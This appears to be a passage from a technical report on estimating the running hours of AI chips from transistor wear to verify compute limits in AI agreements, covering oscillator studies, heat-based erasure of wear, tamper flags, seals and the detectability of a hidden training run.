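An oscillator's frequency also showed only part of the wear, because it reflects the average of the two directions of switching. Under a constant signal, one direction slowed by up to about 2 percent while the other became slightly faster. Measured wear depends on the path timed as well. Logic slowed by about five times as large a percentage as the wiring between logic blocks, so an inspector who timed a path consisting mostly of long connections would see much less wear than one who timed dense logic on the same chip.

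### A larger sample at high temperature

In *A Model for Reproducing the Increase in Ring-Oscillator Frequency Dispersion*, Kishita, Kishida and Kobayashi (2026) describe a test with far more oscillators of each type. They kept a 65 nm test chip at 125 °C and its normal 1.2 V for 300 days and tracked 840 copies of each of four oscillator designs. Between the first 17 minutes and day 116, the average frequency of one design fell by about 0.55 percent.

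The average followed a power law throughout, as in short tests, but the time exponent rose from 0.22 to 0.27. A difference this small can cause a large error in extrapolation. Suppose an inspector calibrates a chip over its first day and extrapolates with an exponent of 0.22, but the wear grows with an exponent of 0.27. After 10,000 hours of use, the inspector would estimate about 39,000 hours.

Both exponents are well above the one-sixth (about 0.17) that researchers often find when they measure single transistors. Kishita and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay between the end of the stress and the reading, since a longer delay gives a higher exponent. The fastest transistor tests take a reading almost immediately, while an oscillator test takes longer. An inspector will always measure after a longer delay than either, so an exponent near 0.25 may be more realistic than one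 near 0.17. That would help slightly, because a small percentage error in the measured shift would cause about four times that error in the estimated hours, instead of six times.

Individual oscillators became erratic after about 12 days. Early in the test, an oscillator's frequency typically varied by 0.59 percent from one reading to the next. By day 116, this had grown to 1.67 percent, three times the average slowdown. The probable cause is random telegraph noise, in which single defects repeatedly capture and release a charge. Averaging one reading from each of 840 oscillators would reduce the noise to about 0.06 percent, if the fluctuations are independent. That is still a tenth of the average slowdown, which translates to an error of roughly 40 percent in the estimated hours of use. To reduce the error further, an inspector would need to repeat the readings over time or use many more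 oscillators.

Two of the four oscillator designs avoid most BTI stress and serve as references for the others, but they also wore and began to slow noticeably after about 35 days. The difference between the stressed and protected oscillators followed the predicted power law for only about 12 days. An inspector who relied on this difference could conclude that a chip had run for weeks when it had run for months.

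The same group had earlier tested a more modern 7 nm FinFET chip, made with a process closer to those used for AI accelerators. That test lasted 144 days (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*). The oscillators slowed, but the chip had too few of them for Kishita and colleagues to draw conclusions about how wear varies.

Igarashi, Uchida and colleagues (2021) compared oscillators made in 7 nm, 16/14 nm and 28 nm processes. They found that the spread in BTI wear among p-type transistors grows with the square root of the average wear, as the Poisson model of defects predicts. The spread was slightly larger at 7 nm, so an inspector would need somewhat more oscillators on a newer chip to get the same precision.

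### Monitors in IBM's servers

IBM built wear monitors into the processors of its z196 mainframe. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) reports more than 500 days of readings from customers' machines. Each 45 nm processor had five monitors, four in its cores and one near its cache.

Each monitor pairs a stressed ring oscillator with a reference oscillator, which the server turns on for about half a millisecond a week. That adds up to about a quarter of a second over ten years, so the reference should hardly wear. A 10-millivolt change in supply voltage changes an oscillator's frequency by about 1 percent. Repeated readings of one oscillator's frequency scattered by 0.6 percent, but the ratio of the two frequencies scattered by only 0.015 percent.

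The monitors worked on machines running customers' ordinary jobs, without anyone opening the server. They also show how much operating conditions can vary between machines of the same model. One system ran at about 80 millivolts more than another and about 13 degrees hotter, and it wore visibly faster. IBM sets each chip's voltage individually to compensate for process variation, so a chip's speed when new can affect how fast it wears.

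If the two systems ran at 53 and 40 °C and the constants from the Bordeaux FPGAs applied, the hotter system's extra voltage would multiply its apparent hours by about 2.6 and its extra heat by about 5. An inspector who assumed identical conditions would credit it with about 13 times as many hours as the cooler system, even if both had run for the same time. The figure for IBM's chips may differ, since they come from an older process.

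IBM's engineers also did not know how much testing and burn-in at the factory had already worn the chips. Lu and Jenkins therefore fitted

Δf = B × [(t + t₀)^n − t₀^n]

Here Δf is the slowdown since the first reading, t is the time since that reading, and t₀ is the unknown earlier time under stress. For one system, the fit gave an exponent of 0.174, but Lu and Jenkins caution that quite different values of B, n and t₀ can fit the data equally well. The second system's temperature varied too much even for this analysis.

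IBM only wanted to check that its processors had enough safety margin, so it could leave t₀ undetermined. An inspector who starts monitoring a used chip needs to find t₀. The bend in the wear curve gives some information about t₀, because an old chip's wear follows a straighter line than a young one's.

The bend is slight. Suppose a chip slowed by 2 percent in 10,000 hours before monitoring began, with n = 0.2. It will slow by a further 0.3 percent over the next 10,000 hours, with 56.8 percent of that slowdown in the first half. If the chip had already run for 15,000 hours, the share would be 55.1 percent. That difference corresponds to 0.005 percent of the chip's frequency, a third of the scatter in a single IBM reading.

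Averaging many readings could resolve a gap of that size if conditions stayed constant. But if the chip ran 1 °C hotter in the second half of the monitoring period, the share would fall to 55.7 percent, assuming an activation energy of 0.1 eV. The inspector would then estimate about 12,900 earlier hours instead of 10,000.

### Hundreds of boards with the same history

The European XFEL, a particle accelerator in Germany, has provided the largest sample of naturally aged chips. Its control system contains 298 FPGAs, made in a 40 nm process, that have run the same firmware since 2017. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared them, after about seven years of use, with seven unused spares. The used chips were significantly slower. Radiation in the accelerator tunnel may have caused some of the difference,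 because chips that received higher doses of gamma rays and neutrons had slowed more.

In the follow-up study, *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, Lanzieri and colleagues read eight oscillators on each chip every two hours for 280 days, while the accelerator was operating. The median frequency fell by 0.064 percent. They also took more detailed readings during two maintenance shutdowns six months apart. All 298 chips slowed between the shutdowns, typically by 0.05 percent and in the worst cases by about 0.10 percent. But almost a tenth of the individual oscillators sped up, possibly because a firmware change had moved work away from them and let their transistors recover.

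These data suggest a way to estimate age without knowing how strongly voltage and temperature affect wear. If wear follows S = A × t^n, its current rate R is nS/t, and so

t = n × S/R

The constant A, which depends on the process, voltage and temperature, cancels if conditions have stayed the same. A 10 percent error in the total shift S then causes a 10 percent error in the estimated hours. If the inspector used the total shift alone, it would cause a 61 percent error at n = 0.2.

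If the XFEL chips follow the power law, a loss of 0.064 percent in 280 days after seven years implies a total slowdown of 2.5 to 3.1 percent, for exponents between 0.25 and 0.2. This is consistent with the few percent that IBM's engineers expected over five to ten years.

The inspector would still need each chip's original speed to calculate S. The average speed of unused spares could be used instead, but any error in that average would shift the estimates for all 298 chips in the same direction. If the speeds of new chips vary with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the average of seven spares has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points, or about a quarter of a 3 percent shift.

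The rate is also a weak point, because it depends on conditions during the inspection. If a prover ran its chips 5 °C hotter than usual during the inspection, they would wear about 29 percent faster, using the constants from the earlier temperature example, and would appear to have run for 22 percent fewer hours than they had. The XFEL chips also differed from one another, even though they had run the same firmware for the same time. If a chip's total shift is typical but it is now wearing at twice the typical rate, the formula will halve its estimated age.

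Replacing a chip can also look like wear. Between the two shutdowns, technicians replaced one XFEL board with another that had been used at a different facility, and the new board's frequency was 11.24 percent lower. Wear would take thousands of years to cause a drop that large, so the swap was obvious. If the replacement's frequency had been only half a percent lower, it would look like ordinary wear. An inspector would have to check each chip's identity at every reading to rule this out.

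### Reading wear on rented hardware

In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) took readings remotely from FPGAs that Amazon rents out in its data centres. Customers can load their own circuits onto these chips, which let the researchers measure small changes in signal delay. They found that a circuit holding constant data for 200 hours left BTI traces that a later customer could read, even after Amazon had wiped the chip.

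So wear on data-centre hardware can be read remotely, although an inspector would still need the manufacturer's help to read it on a GPU. A prover also has a reason to refuse detailed readings, because wear can reveal the data a chip has held. Averages over large areas of the chip would reveal less.

When Drewes and colleagues repeated the test on a new FPGA in their laboratory, the same 200 hours of stress changed its delays at least five times as much as the rented chip's. They attribute this partly to the age of the rented chip, which could have been in service for up to four years. In principle, an inspector could estimate a chip's earlier use from how much it changes under new stress. The test on input and output pads may have relied on the same effect.

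The power law shows why converting the response to hours would be unreliable. At n = 0.2, a response one-fifth as large as a new chip's corresponds to only about 115 hours of earlier stress under the same conditions. After four years of continuous stress, the response would be about 0.3 percent of a new chip's, probably too small to detect. The wires that the researchers tested may have been used little, or may have recovered between customers. The laboratory chip was kept at a steady 60 °C, while the rented chip's temperature was unknown. The test is therefore better evidence of the recent history of a few wires than of how long the whole chip has run.

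### Intel's unstable desktop processors

In 2024, many owners of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors reported crashes. Intel traced the problem to a clock circuit in the processor cores that aged quickly at high voltage and temperature. The damage distorted the clock signal and raised the minimum voltage the processor needed to work reliably, an effect Intel called "Vmin shift".

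The main cause was excessive voltage, not long use. Some motherboards allowed more power than Intel recommended, and faults in the processors' control software caused them to request too high a voltage. One of these faults could raise the voltage while the processor was idle or lightly loaded. New software limited the voltage but could not repair processors that were already damaged.

Two of these processors could therefore have run for the same number of hours and have very different amounts of wear, depending on the motherboard and when the owner updated the software. An inspector who knew only how worn a processor was could not have calculated how long it had run.

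The case also shows a drawback of using minimum working voltage to measure wear. The first circuit to fail determines the processor's minimum voltage, so one vulnerable circuit can hide the condition of billions of other transistors. An average over many ring oscillators would be less sensitive to a single weak circuit. Records of software updates would help an inspector interpret either measurement, because they show when the voltage rules changed.

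### Signs of age in data-centre GPUs

No published study appears to have used wear to estimate how many hours a data-centre GPU has run, and there appear to be no public measurements of how such GPUs' frequency, minimum voltage or leakage changes from new through years of known use. Operators see other signs of age, some of which have little to do with transistors.

| Sign | Possible link to hours | Other causes of change |
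|---|---|---|
| Highest working frequency at a fixed voltage | Falls as transistors slow | Temperature, original speed |
| Minimum working voltage | Rises as transistors slow | One weak circuit, changes to the test |
| Leakage current | Falls as threshold voltage rises | Temperature, original leakage |
| Thermal resistance | Rises as the material under the cooler deteriorates | Repairs, new coolers, coolant flow |
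| Memory errors | Accumulate while the memory has power | Altitude, weak cells, replaced parts |
| Failures across a fleet | Accumulate with total chip-hours | Workload, age, incomplete records |

Frequency at a fixed voltage is the closest equivalent to the laboratory measurements. The clock speed a GPU reports during ordinary work is a poor substitute, because the GPU adjusts its clock and voltage to stay within power and temperature limits. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because warmer midday air changed these settings. A daily swing of that size could hide years of wear. The inspector would have to switch off these adjustments, along with any adaptive voltage scaling, and hold the chip at a known temperature.

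Thermal resistance is the rise in a chip's temperature for each watt of power. For example, a GPU that draws 700 watts and runs 35 °C hotter than its coolant has a thermal resistance of 0.05 °C per watt. The material that carries heat from the chip to the cooler can dry out or shift with repeated heating and cooling, so thermal resistance may depend more on the number of jobs started and stopped than on hours of use. Replacing the material resets the measurement.

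Thermal resistance may be more useful for correcting other estimates. If it rose by 10 percent, the GPU in the example would run 3.5 °C hotter at the same power. With the constants used earlier, that would add about 20 percent to the hours estimated from BTI. A record of cooling repairs would help the inspector reconstruct the chip's temperature over time.

Some memory errors come from cosmic rays and other radiation, not wear. In a steady environment, their number should grow in proportion to powered hours, without the flattening that makes BTI hard to convert into hours. But radiation varies with altitude, and a few faulty cells can produce more errors than all the others combined. Counting errors also depends on the GPU's own records, so it is closer to reading a usage log than to measuring wear.

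Failure counts can help estimate how long a whole fleet has run, but they reveal very little about one chip. In 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, Meta had 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory, or roughly one per 95,000 GPU-hours. If the failure rate were known and constant, a count of 220 would give the fleet's total hours with a random error of about 7 percent.

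In practice, the failure rate would be unknown and would change over time. New machines often fail at a higher rate while operators remove defective parts, and a change in cooling or workload can alter the rate later. Replacements also leave the fleet with chips of different ages. Most importantly, the prover itself would count the failures. An inspector could compare the count with the manufacturer's warranty returns, but the prover might keep its broken GPUs instead of returning them.

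### A calibration experiment for GPUs

Researchers could fill this gap by running new GPUs under known conditions and testing whether another team can work out how long each one ran. They would need the manufacturer's help to measure frequency at a fixed voltage, minimum working voltage, leakage and the power-on state of the memory. They would take the first readings before any use beyond factory testing, and ask the manufacturer for details of any burn-in.

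One possible design uses 60 GPUs of the same model in 12 groups of five. The groups would cover every combination of three workloads (powered on but idle, training, and answering users' queries), two temperatures and two voltage limits. Comparing the idle and training groups at the same temperature and voltage would show whether any of the measurements can distinguish computing hours from powered hours. Six more GPUs would stay in storage without power, so any change in their readings would come from the test equipment rather than wear.

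The GPUs should come from at least four production lots, spread evenly across the groups. Chips from the same lot share many properties, so using only one lot would make the method look more accurate than it would be on chips from other lots. The Bordeaux researchers lost three of their nine boards before their test ended, probably to faults in other components, so the experiment would also need spares for the hottest groups.

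Because wear slows with time, the researchers should space the readings widely, for example at 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 hours. Before each reading, they would bring the GPU to the same temperature and wait the same time after shutdown, to control for recovery. If the GPU had slowed by about 1 percent, they would need measurements repeatable to about 0.01 percent of the frequency to distinguish 10,000 hours from 12,000 with any confidence.

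A blind test would come next. A separate team would run another 20 GPUs for different lengths of time, with idle periods, voltage changes and cooling repairs like those in a real data centre. The first team would receive only the readings and the records an inspector could expect to have. It would estimate each GPU's running hours, with a margin of error, before learning the true figures. Making the estimates both with and without temperature records would show how much those records improve them.

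If all 80 powered GPUs ran for 10,000 hours, the experiment would take about 14 months and 800,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost $1.6 million, excluding staff and test equipment. The researchers could recover some of this cost by having the training and query groups do useful work.

Retired GPUs could provide results sooner than a new experiment. A cloud company could supply chips with several years of job and temperature logs, and the manufacturer could look up their original test readings. The study could cover thousands of GPUs, at much greater ages than a new experiment would reach. But it would miss the GPUs that failed in service, which may be the ones that wore fastest.

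## Tests of whether wear can be erased, and whether erasure shows

A prover could gain from falsifying a wear reading in either direction. If its chips look less worn than they are, the verifier will underestimate how long they have run. If they already look heavily worn at the first inspection, later use will hardly change the reading, because wear slows with age. Most research deals with the first kind, since dealers who sell used chips as new also want them to look less worn. Heat speeds up recovery from wear, so several groups have measured how much wear it removes and whether the chip shows signs of the treatment afterwards.

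Even partial erasure would be worthwhile for a prover who wants to understate a chip's hours. If heat removed only 10 percent of a BTI shift, the estimated hours would fall by 41 percent with an exponent of n = 0.2. A 10 percent loss of an HCD shift would lower them by 19 percent with an exponent of 0.5.

### How much wear heat removes

In 2022, Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues slowed ring oscillators on a 28 nm test chip by stressing them at 2.4 V, and later heated them. After a day and a half at room temperature, more than 80 percent of the slowdown remained. Twelve hours at 200 °C then reduced it to about a quarter, and further heating at that temperature had little effect. After a final stage at 300 °C, 10 percent remained in the oscillators that had been stressed without oscillating, and 3 percent in those that had oscillated during the stress.

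The team's 2024 tests (Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues) were much larger, with 286 new monitors. Of these, 130 were ordinary oscillators, which wear mainly through BTI, and 156 were True-HCD monitors, which wear mainly through hot carriers. The team stressed each monitor for 50 minutes, then left it unpowered for just under three hours at one of 13 temperatures from 25 to 325 °C.

| Monitor | Stress voltage | Slowdown before heating | Most that heat removed |
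|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 V | Small | All |
| Ordinary | 2.4 V | About 40 percent | Over 95 percent |
| True-HCD | 1.2 V | Small | Up to 100 percent |
| True-HCD | 1.8 V | About 21 percent | About 65 percent |
| True-HCD | 2.4 V | About 95 percent | 25 to 30 percent |

The tests covered only two monitors for each combination of design, voltage and temperature, so they show the trend well but give little information about how much individual monitors differ.

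The lightly worn True-HCD monitors matter most for an inspector, because ordinary use wears chips lightly. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues attribute the heavily worn monitors' resistance to erasure to broken bonds and to defects that hold their charge for a very long time. Light stress produced little of this lasting damage. By the earlier extrapolation, a True-HCD monitor might slow by 3 to 22 percent over 10,000 hours at normal voltage, and the closest match in the table is the monitor stressed at 1.8 V. If the shift grows with the square root of operating time, using heat to remove 65 percent of it from a monitor in service would reduce the estimated hours to 12 percent of the true figure.

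Years at normal voltage may cause a different mix of damage from 50 minutes at twice that voltage, and these tests can't show whether slow wear is harder to erase with heat. The tests also didn't include a complete accelerator. A GPU module also contains stacked memory, solder and a circuit board, all of which heat can damage.

Stronger heat can erase even severe hot-carrier damage. In *Towards understanding recovery of hot-carrier induced degradation* (2018), de Jong, Salm and Schmitz heated older, much larger n-type transistors, with gates at least 0.6 micrometres long, to between 350 and 400 °C. The transistors' threshold voltages returned to their original values. The 30 percent limit for imec's most worn monitors may therefore be due to the range of the test rather than a physical barrier. The conference abstract *Full Recovery of PFET NBTI and NFET PBTI* reports that heat also fully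 reversed BTI in both p-type and n-type transistors with high-k metal gates, the kind imec's chips use.

### Signs of heating in ordinary circuits

De Jong and colleagues heated worn transistors and tracked both the threshold voltage and the transconductance, which is how strongly the current responds to a change in gate voltage. At moderate temperatures, the threshold voltage recovered faster than the transconductance. A partly recovered transistor therefore had a combination of the two that it had not had at any earlier stage of wear.

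An inspector who could measure both might recognise such a transistor. But De Jong and colleagues had direct electrical contact with each transistor, and nobody has such access to the logic of a finished GPU. To apply this to a GPU, someone would first have to find two measurable properties of a whole circuit that recover at different rates.

Some of the oscillators that imec stressed at 1.8 V in 2022 became slightly faster than when new. If the manufacturer had recorded a chip's original frequency, an inspector who found a higher one would have reason to suspect heating. The higher frequency would not prove it, since a small error in temperature or voltage could produce the same reading, and almost a tenth of the oscillators at the European XFEL sped up during normal service.

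Above about 450 °C, the threshold voltages in de Jong and colleagues' transistors rose again, and further heating at lower temperatures did not bring them down. That is far hotter than an assembled module is built to withstand, so this permanent change is unlikely to help reveal erasure in accelerators.

The chip's response to new stress might be another clue, since used chips slow less than new ones when stressed. *Reliability vs. Security* (Rahman, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2016) describes an FPGA test in which the responses of used chips also varied more from chip to chip. A heated chip might respond like a new one if the heat had repaired all the old damage, but might still respond like a used one if the heat had emptied some defects without repairing them. None of these studies tested this on heated chips.

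### Why an unworn reference gives little protection

A prover could defeat an odometer by wearing its reference oscillator as well. Cutting the reference's power during normal operation keeps it fresh in honest use, but doesn't stop a prover who can control the switch.

*Self-contained LDO Odometer to Detect Recycled Counterfeit AMS Chips* (Roy, Chen and Forte, 2023) describes an odometer that measures wear in a voltage regulator, a circuit that supplies the rest of a chip with a steady voltage. An earlier design had separate external pins for selecting the used path and the reference path, so anyone with access to the pins could wear down the reference path alone. The new design has a single pin that turns on both paths for a measurement, and the chip compares them internally.

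The change reduced sensitivity somewhat. In simulations of a 45 nm design, Roy and colleagues detected 98 percent of chips with two months of use and 11 percent of those with one month, without rejecting any new chips. The earlier design could detect ten days of use with similar accuracy. The reference in the new circuit also carries current during a measurement, so the chip should limit how long and how often anyone can take one.

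Heating can hide a chip's wear even when access is controlled. An unworn reference has no wear to lose, so heating hardly changes it, while the stressed oscillator recovers towards it. The pair then looks like one from a newer chip. A factory reading stored outside the chip has the same weakness, except in the unusual case where the chip ends up faster than that reading. To detect heating, the inspector needs something on the chip that was already worn when the chip left the factory.

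### Monitors worn on purpose

Imec's tamper flag uses monitors of this kind. While the chips are still on the wafer, the manufacturer strongly stresses some monitors, records how much they have slowed, and leaves others fresh. Once the chip is in service, the fresh monitors wear along with it. The stressed ones stay disconnected from the power supply, so they can only recover.

The manufacturer then calculates how much the worn monitors could recover in normal use, given the chip's age and permitted temperatures. An inspector powers the monitors for a few microseconds and checks whether their remaining slowdown is within the expected range. Suppose a monitor left the factory 21 percent slower than new, and five years of permitted use could reduce that slowdown only to 18 percent. If the inspector measures 12 percent, the chip has been heated above its permitted temperatures.

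The two sets of monitors have to be read together.

| Fresh monitors | Monitors worn at the factory | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Some wear | Recovery within the range | The age estimate can stand |
| Some wear | Too much recovery | Heat has removed part of the record |
| Almost no wear | Almost complete recovery | Strong heat has removed most of the record |
| More wear than the chip's age allows | Recovery within the range | Harsher conditions than declared, or a wrong date |

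The first three rows follow Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues' original proposal. In the third case, the fresh monitors alone would have suggested a new chip.

To reveal attempts to erase wear with heat, a monitor must recover slowly in normal use but noticeably under strong heat. Ordinary oscillators stressed at 1.2 V lost more than 45 percent of their slowdown at room temperature in under three hours, so their recovery would be weak evidence of later heating. A monitor that never recovered would not reveal heating either. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues prefer strongly stressed True-HCD monitors, whose recovery falls between these extremes. They also found that monitors stressed at different voltages recover at different rates, so an inspector could check several against one another.

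These monitors need the same protection as a reference oscillator, because a prover who could stress them again might hide the recovery with new wear. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues call the flag an unequivocal sign of tampering, but their experiments measured recovery, not how often an inspector using the flag would catch a heated chip or accuse an honest owner.

### Soldering, repairs and hot running

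Soldering is the most obvious innocent reason a chip might be flagged. Nexperia's *Reflow soldering profile* gives a peak temperature of 245 °C for classifying large packages with lead-free solder. According to Microchip's *Reflow Profile*, a package spends 60 to 150 seconds above 217 °C. Every GPU is soldered before it reaches a data centre, and a repair may heat it again.

De Jong and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect. They fitted the recovery of their transistors with repair energies centred on 1.39 eV. For a defect with energy E, two periods of heating have the same effect if

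t₁ × exp(−E/kT₁) = t₂ × exp(−E/kT₂)

where t is the time and T the absolute temperature. At 1.39 eV, 100 seconds at 230 °C would repair as much as about 12,000 hours at 85 °C. The constants for modern accelerators may be quite different, but the example shows that one soldering step could look like more than a year of hot running.

The manufacturer can account for the first soldering by measuring the worn monitors again once the module is complete. Later repairs need records, ideally with readings from before and after. Without these, the verifier would have to allow for the possibility that any chip had been repaired, and a prover could heat a chip by a similar amount without raising the flag.

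Hot operation causes a similar difficulty. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues found that worn True-HCD monitors recovered faster at 150 °C, a temperature some automotive chips must withstand, than at 75 °C. A range wide enough for the hottest permitted data centre would be too wide for a cool one. To narrow the range, the verifier would need the prover's own temperature records. The range also depends on the researchers' ten-year extrapolation from short tests.

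Comparing two kinds of worn monitor with different repair energies could help distinguish a short period of strong heat from a long period of mild heat. In the equation above, an hour at 200 °C has the same effect as about 57,000 hours at 85 °C if the repair energy is 1.39 eV, but only about 2,600 hours if it is 1.0 eV. Running at 85 °C for 2,600 hours could therefore explain the second monitor's recovery but not the first's. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues proposed solving for time and temperature in this way in 2022, but their two kinds of monitor were too similar for it to work well. After the first stage at 200 °C, one retained 22 percent of its slowdown and the other 25 percent. Repair energy also varies among real defects, which makes the solution less precise.

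In *Towards Complete Recovery of Circuit Degradation by Annealing With On-Chip Heaters*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2023) describe a heater inside a test chip that can raise the temperature by up to 300 °C within milliseconds. They suggest using such heaters to extend the life of chips in service. A data centre that did so would regularly erase its chips' wear record for a legitimate economic reason, so an agreement would have to forbid these treatments or require a reading before each one.

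### Flags across a large fleet

An inspector can discover widespread tampering by testing a random sample of chips. *A small tamper-resistant anti-recycling IC sensor with a reused I/O interface* proposes combining such sampling with a sensor based on the near-permanent changes that hot carriers cause. In simulations of a 65 nm design, a sample of 60 chips was enough to identify a recycled batch at a significance level of 0.01.

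Perhaps only some of the chips in a data centre would have been heated. If 7.4 percent had been heated and the flag always worked, an inspector who tested 60 chips at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one heated chip. If only 1 percent had been heated, the inspector would need to test about 460 chips for the same chance.

But a larger sample produces more false alarms. If 1 percent of honest chips were flagged because of undocumented repairs, a sample of 460 would contain four or five false alarms. One flagged chip is therefore a reason to check repair records and test neighbouring chips. If the flagged chips all came from the same racks or had all been out of service in the same month, an innocent explanation would be harder to believe.

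### When the record is gone

The flag can show that a wear reading is invalid, but it can't recover the true hours. In principle, an inspector could use the worn monitors to estimate what share of the wear had disappeared, then correct the age estimate. This works badly after strong heating. Suppose 5 percent of a BTI shift remains, but the inspector knows only that the share is between 4 and 6 percent. At n = 0.2, the corrected hours could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 times the true figure.

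Even if its wear record has been erased, a chip can't have run for longer than it has existed, and its running time since the last valid reading can't exceed the time that has passed. If inspectors read the chips every three months, a flag would normally put no more than about 2,200 hours per chip in doubt. The verifier could count all those hours as computing time unless the prover supplied other evidence. This rule would remove most of the benefit of erasing the record, but it would be harsh on honest provers if false alarms were common.

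The flag also has to be built into the chip from the start. For GPUs already in use, an inspector would have to rely on the indirect signs described above and on control of the chips from the first inspection onwards.

### Wear added before the first reading

If a verifier measures only changes after the first inspection, an owner could make later use harder to detect by wearing the chip heavily beforehand. Tests for recycled chips rarely consider this, since dealers gain nothing by making a chip look older. At n = 0.2, if a chip already has as much BTI as 100,000 hours of normal use would cause, another 10,000 hours will add only 3 percent as much slowing as a new chip's first 10,000 hours. A slowdown that would have been 2 percent becomes 0.06 percent.

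The best defence is a factory reading that the manufacturer sends directly to the verifier. For chips without such a record, the verifier can again compare the wear with the chip's age. The wear in this example would take more than eleven years of normal use, so in a two-year-old chip it would suggest excessive voltage or heat. However, only about 42 percent of the shift exceeds what two years of continuous use would cause, and a supply voltage 9 percent above the assumed value could explain that excess.

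Comparing BTI with HCD might show that raised voltage caused the wear, as in the overclocking work by Diaz Fortuny and colleagues, but it would not make later use easier to measure. The verifier might have to treat the chip as unreadable and rely on other monitoring, whether the owner had worn it deliberately or just run it hard.

### Chip identity and seals

A prover could hide wear without altering any chip by showing the inspector a less used one, so each wear reading needs to be tied to a known chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI chips unique identifiers. Inspectors would check these against the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering with the hardware.

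A printed serial number is easy to copy. A stronger identifier uses process variation, the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. Rahman and colleagues discuss physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn these differences into a response specific to one chip. One example is the pattern of values that SRAM cells take at power-on. Wear changes some of these values, so the check has to accept a partial match, and the verifier should update its record at each inspection.

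Identifying the chip may not be enough if someone can move it to another board. Wang, Han and Tehranipoor (2019) point out in *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array* that existing tests examine chips and circuit boards separately, so they can't establish that a whole system is authentic. They propose using oscillators on the chip to check the whole system. A link between chip and board would make it harder to remove a GPU, treat it to erase wear, and return it unnoticed.

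Seals could show whether anyone had opened a server between readings. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses tamper-evident seals with unique identifiers on containers of nuclear material, and Wasil and colleagues cite this as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Inspectors could take readings without breaking the seal if the odometer, like IBM's monitors, could be read through the server's own connections. An intact seal would make swapping or oven heating unlikely, but it would not prevent the prover from changing the voltage or running the chip hot.

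Repairs would break many seals. Meta's Llama 3 run had about four interruptions a day from faulty GPUs or GPU memory. If half of those faults required someone to open a server, inspectors would need to account for about 60 openings a month. They could station staff at the site, or require technicians to record the identities of the removed and replacement chips, keep the removed chip for inspection and fit a new numbered seal. Measuring the replacement's wear before installation would give inspectors a baseline for that chip.

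## How large an error would hide a training run

To hide a training run, a prover has to hide the chip-hours it used, and wear could expose those hours only if they were large compared with the error in the estimate. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI chips, so the example below is an original calculation. Figures without a named source come from the example's stated assumptions.

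### A hidden run on two-year-old chips

Suppose a prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Each chip does an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak rate. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or 694 hours on each chip, which is 29 days. The other assumptions are:

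- The chips ran without a break for two years, or 17,520 hours, at 60 °C and 0.90 V. The prover declares 16,826 hours and says the chips were switched off for the other 29 days.
- BTI follows the power law with the constants used earlier: n = 0.2, an activation energy of 0.1 eV and a voltage exponent of about 4.
- The chips have slowed by 2 percent since they were new.
- The manufacturer recorded each chip's original frequency, and the verifier trusts the record.
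- Nobody has tampered with the wear, and recovery is negligible.

The hidden run makes up 4 percent of the hours, but it changes the accumulated shift by only 0.8 percent because wear grows so slowly in old chips. The shift is (17,520 ÷ 16,826)^0.2 = 1.008 times what it would be if the prover were honest. If the total slowdown is 2 percent, the difference is 0.016 percent of the chip's frequency.

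The best monitors described earlier resolve changes of about 0.01 to 0.02 percent, so they could only just detect this one. If the chips had slowed by only 0.2 percent in total, like the coolest of the Bordeaux FPGAs, the hidden run would have changed the frequency by 0.0016 percent, far less than any of these monitors can resolve.

### Random and shared errors in a sample

Averaging over many chips reduces random error. If the estimates for single chips scatter by 50 percent around the true hours, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen chips has a random error of 50 ÷ √1,000, or about 1.6 percent. The hidden run is about 2.5 times that error. Measuring 2,500 chips would reduce the error to 1 percent, and measuring 10,000 would reduce it to 0.5 percent.

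A scatter of 50 percent in estimated running time is plausible for a simple monitor. At n = 0.2, this corresponds to a scatter of about 10 percent in the shift.

The verifier should average the chips' shifts first and then convert the average to hours. The conversion raises the shift to the fifth power, which exaggerates high readings more than low ones, so converting each chip's shift and then averaging the hours gives a result about 10 percent too high. That error alone would make an honest prover look guilty. Averaging the shifts first avoids it, but introduces a smaller bias if the chips have really run for different times. If their hours vary by 20 percent, the estimated average is about 1.6 percent too low. The verifier can correct for both biases if it knows the size of each kind of variation.

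A shared error affects every chip in the same way, so a larger sample does not reduce it. If the verifier assumes an average temperature 1 °C too low, every estimate rises by about 5 percent, which is more than the hidden run would add. With the constants from the Bordeaux FPGAs, the same mistake would raise the estimates by about 12 percent.

Any one of the errors in the next table would lower the estimate enough to cancel the hidden run.

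| Quantity | Error that cancels the hidden run |
|---|---|
| Average temperature | Assumed 0.8 °C too high |
| Average supply voltage | Assumed 2 millivolts too high |
| Duty factor | Assumed to be 0.51 instead of 0.50 |
| Time exponent | Assumed to be 0.203 instead of 0.200 |
| Average original frequency | Recorded 0.016 percent too low |

The row for the time exponent assumes that the verifier calibrated the wear on chips with 1,000 hours of use and extrapolated from there. Published exponents differ by far more than 0.003, so the verifier would need a long calibration on the same model of chip.

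Comparing chips with one another removes some of these errors. If the prover says that only half of its racks were off, the verifier can compare those racks with the rest. With 1,000 chips in each group, the random error in the difference is 2.2 percent, and with 4,000 in each it is 1.1 percent. The verifier could then detect the hidden run, unless one group had run about 1 °C cooler than the other. If the prover used every chip equally, the verifier would have no comparison group.

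### A run on part of a larger fleet

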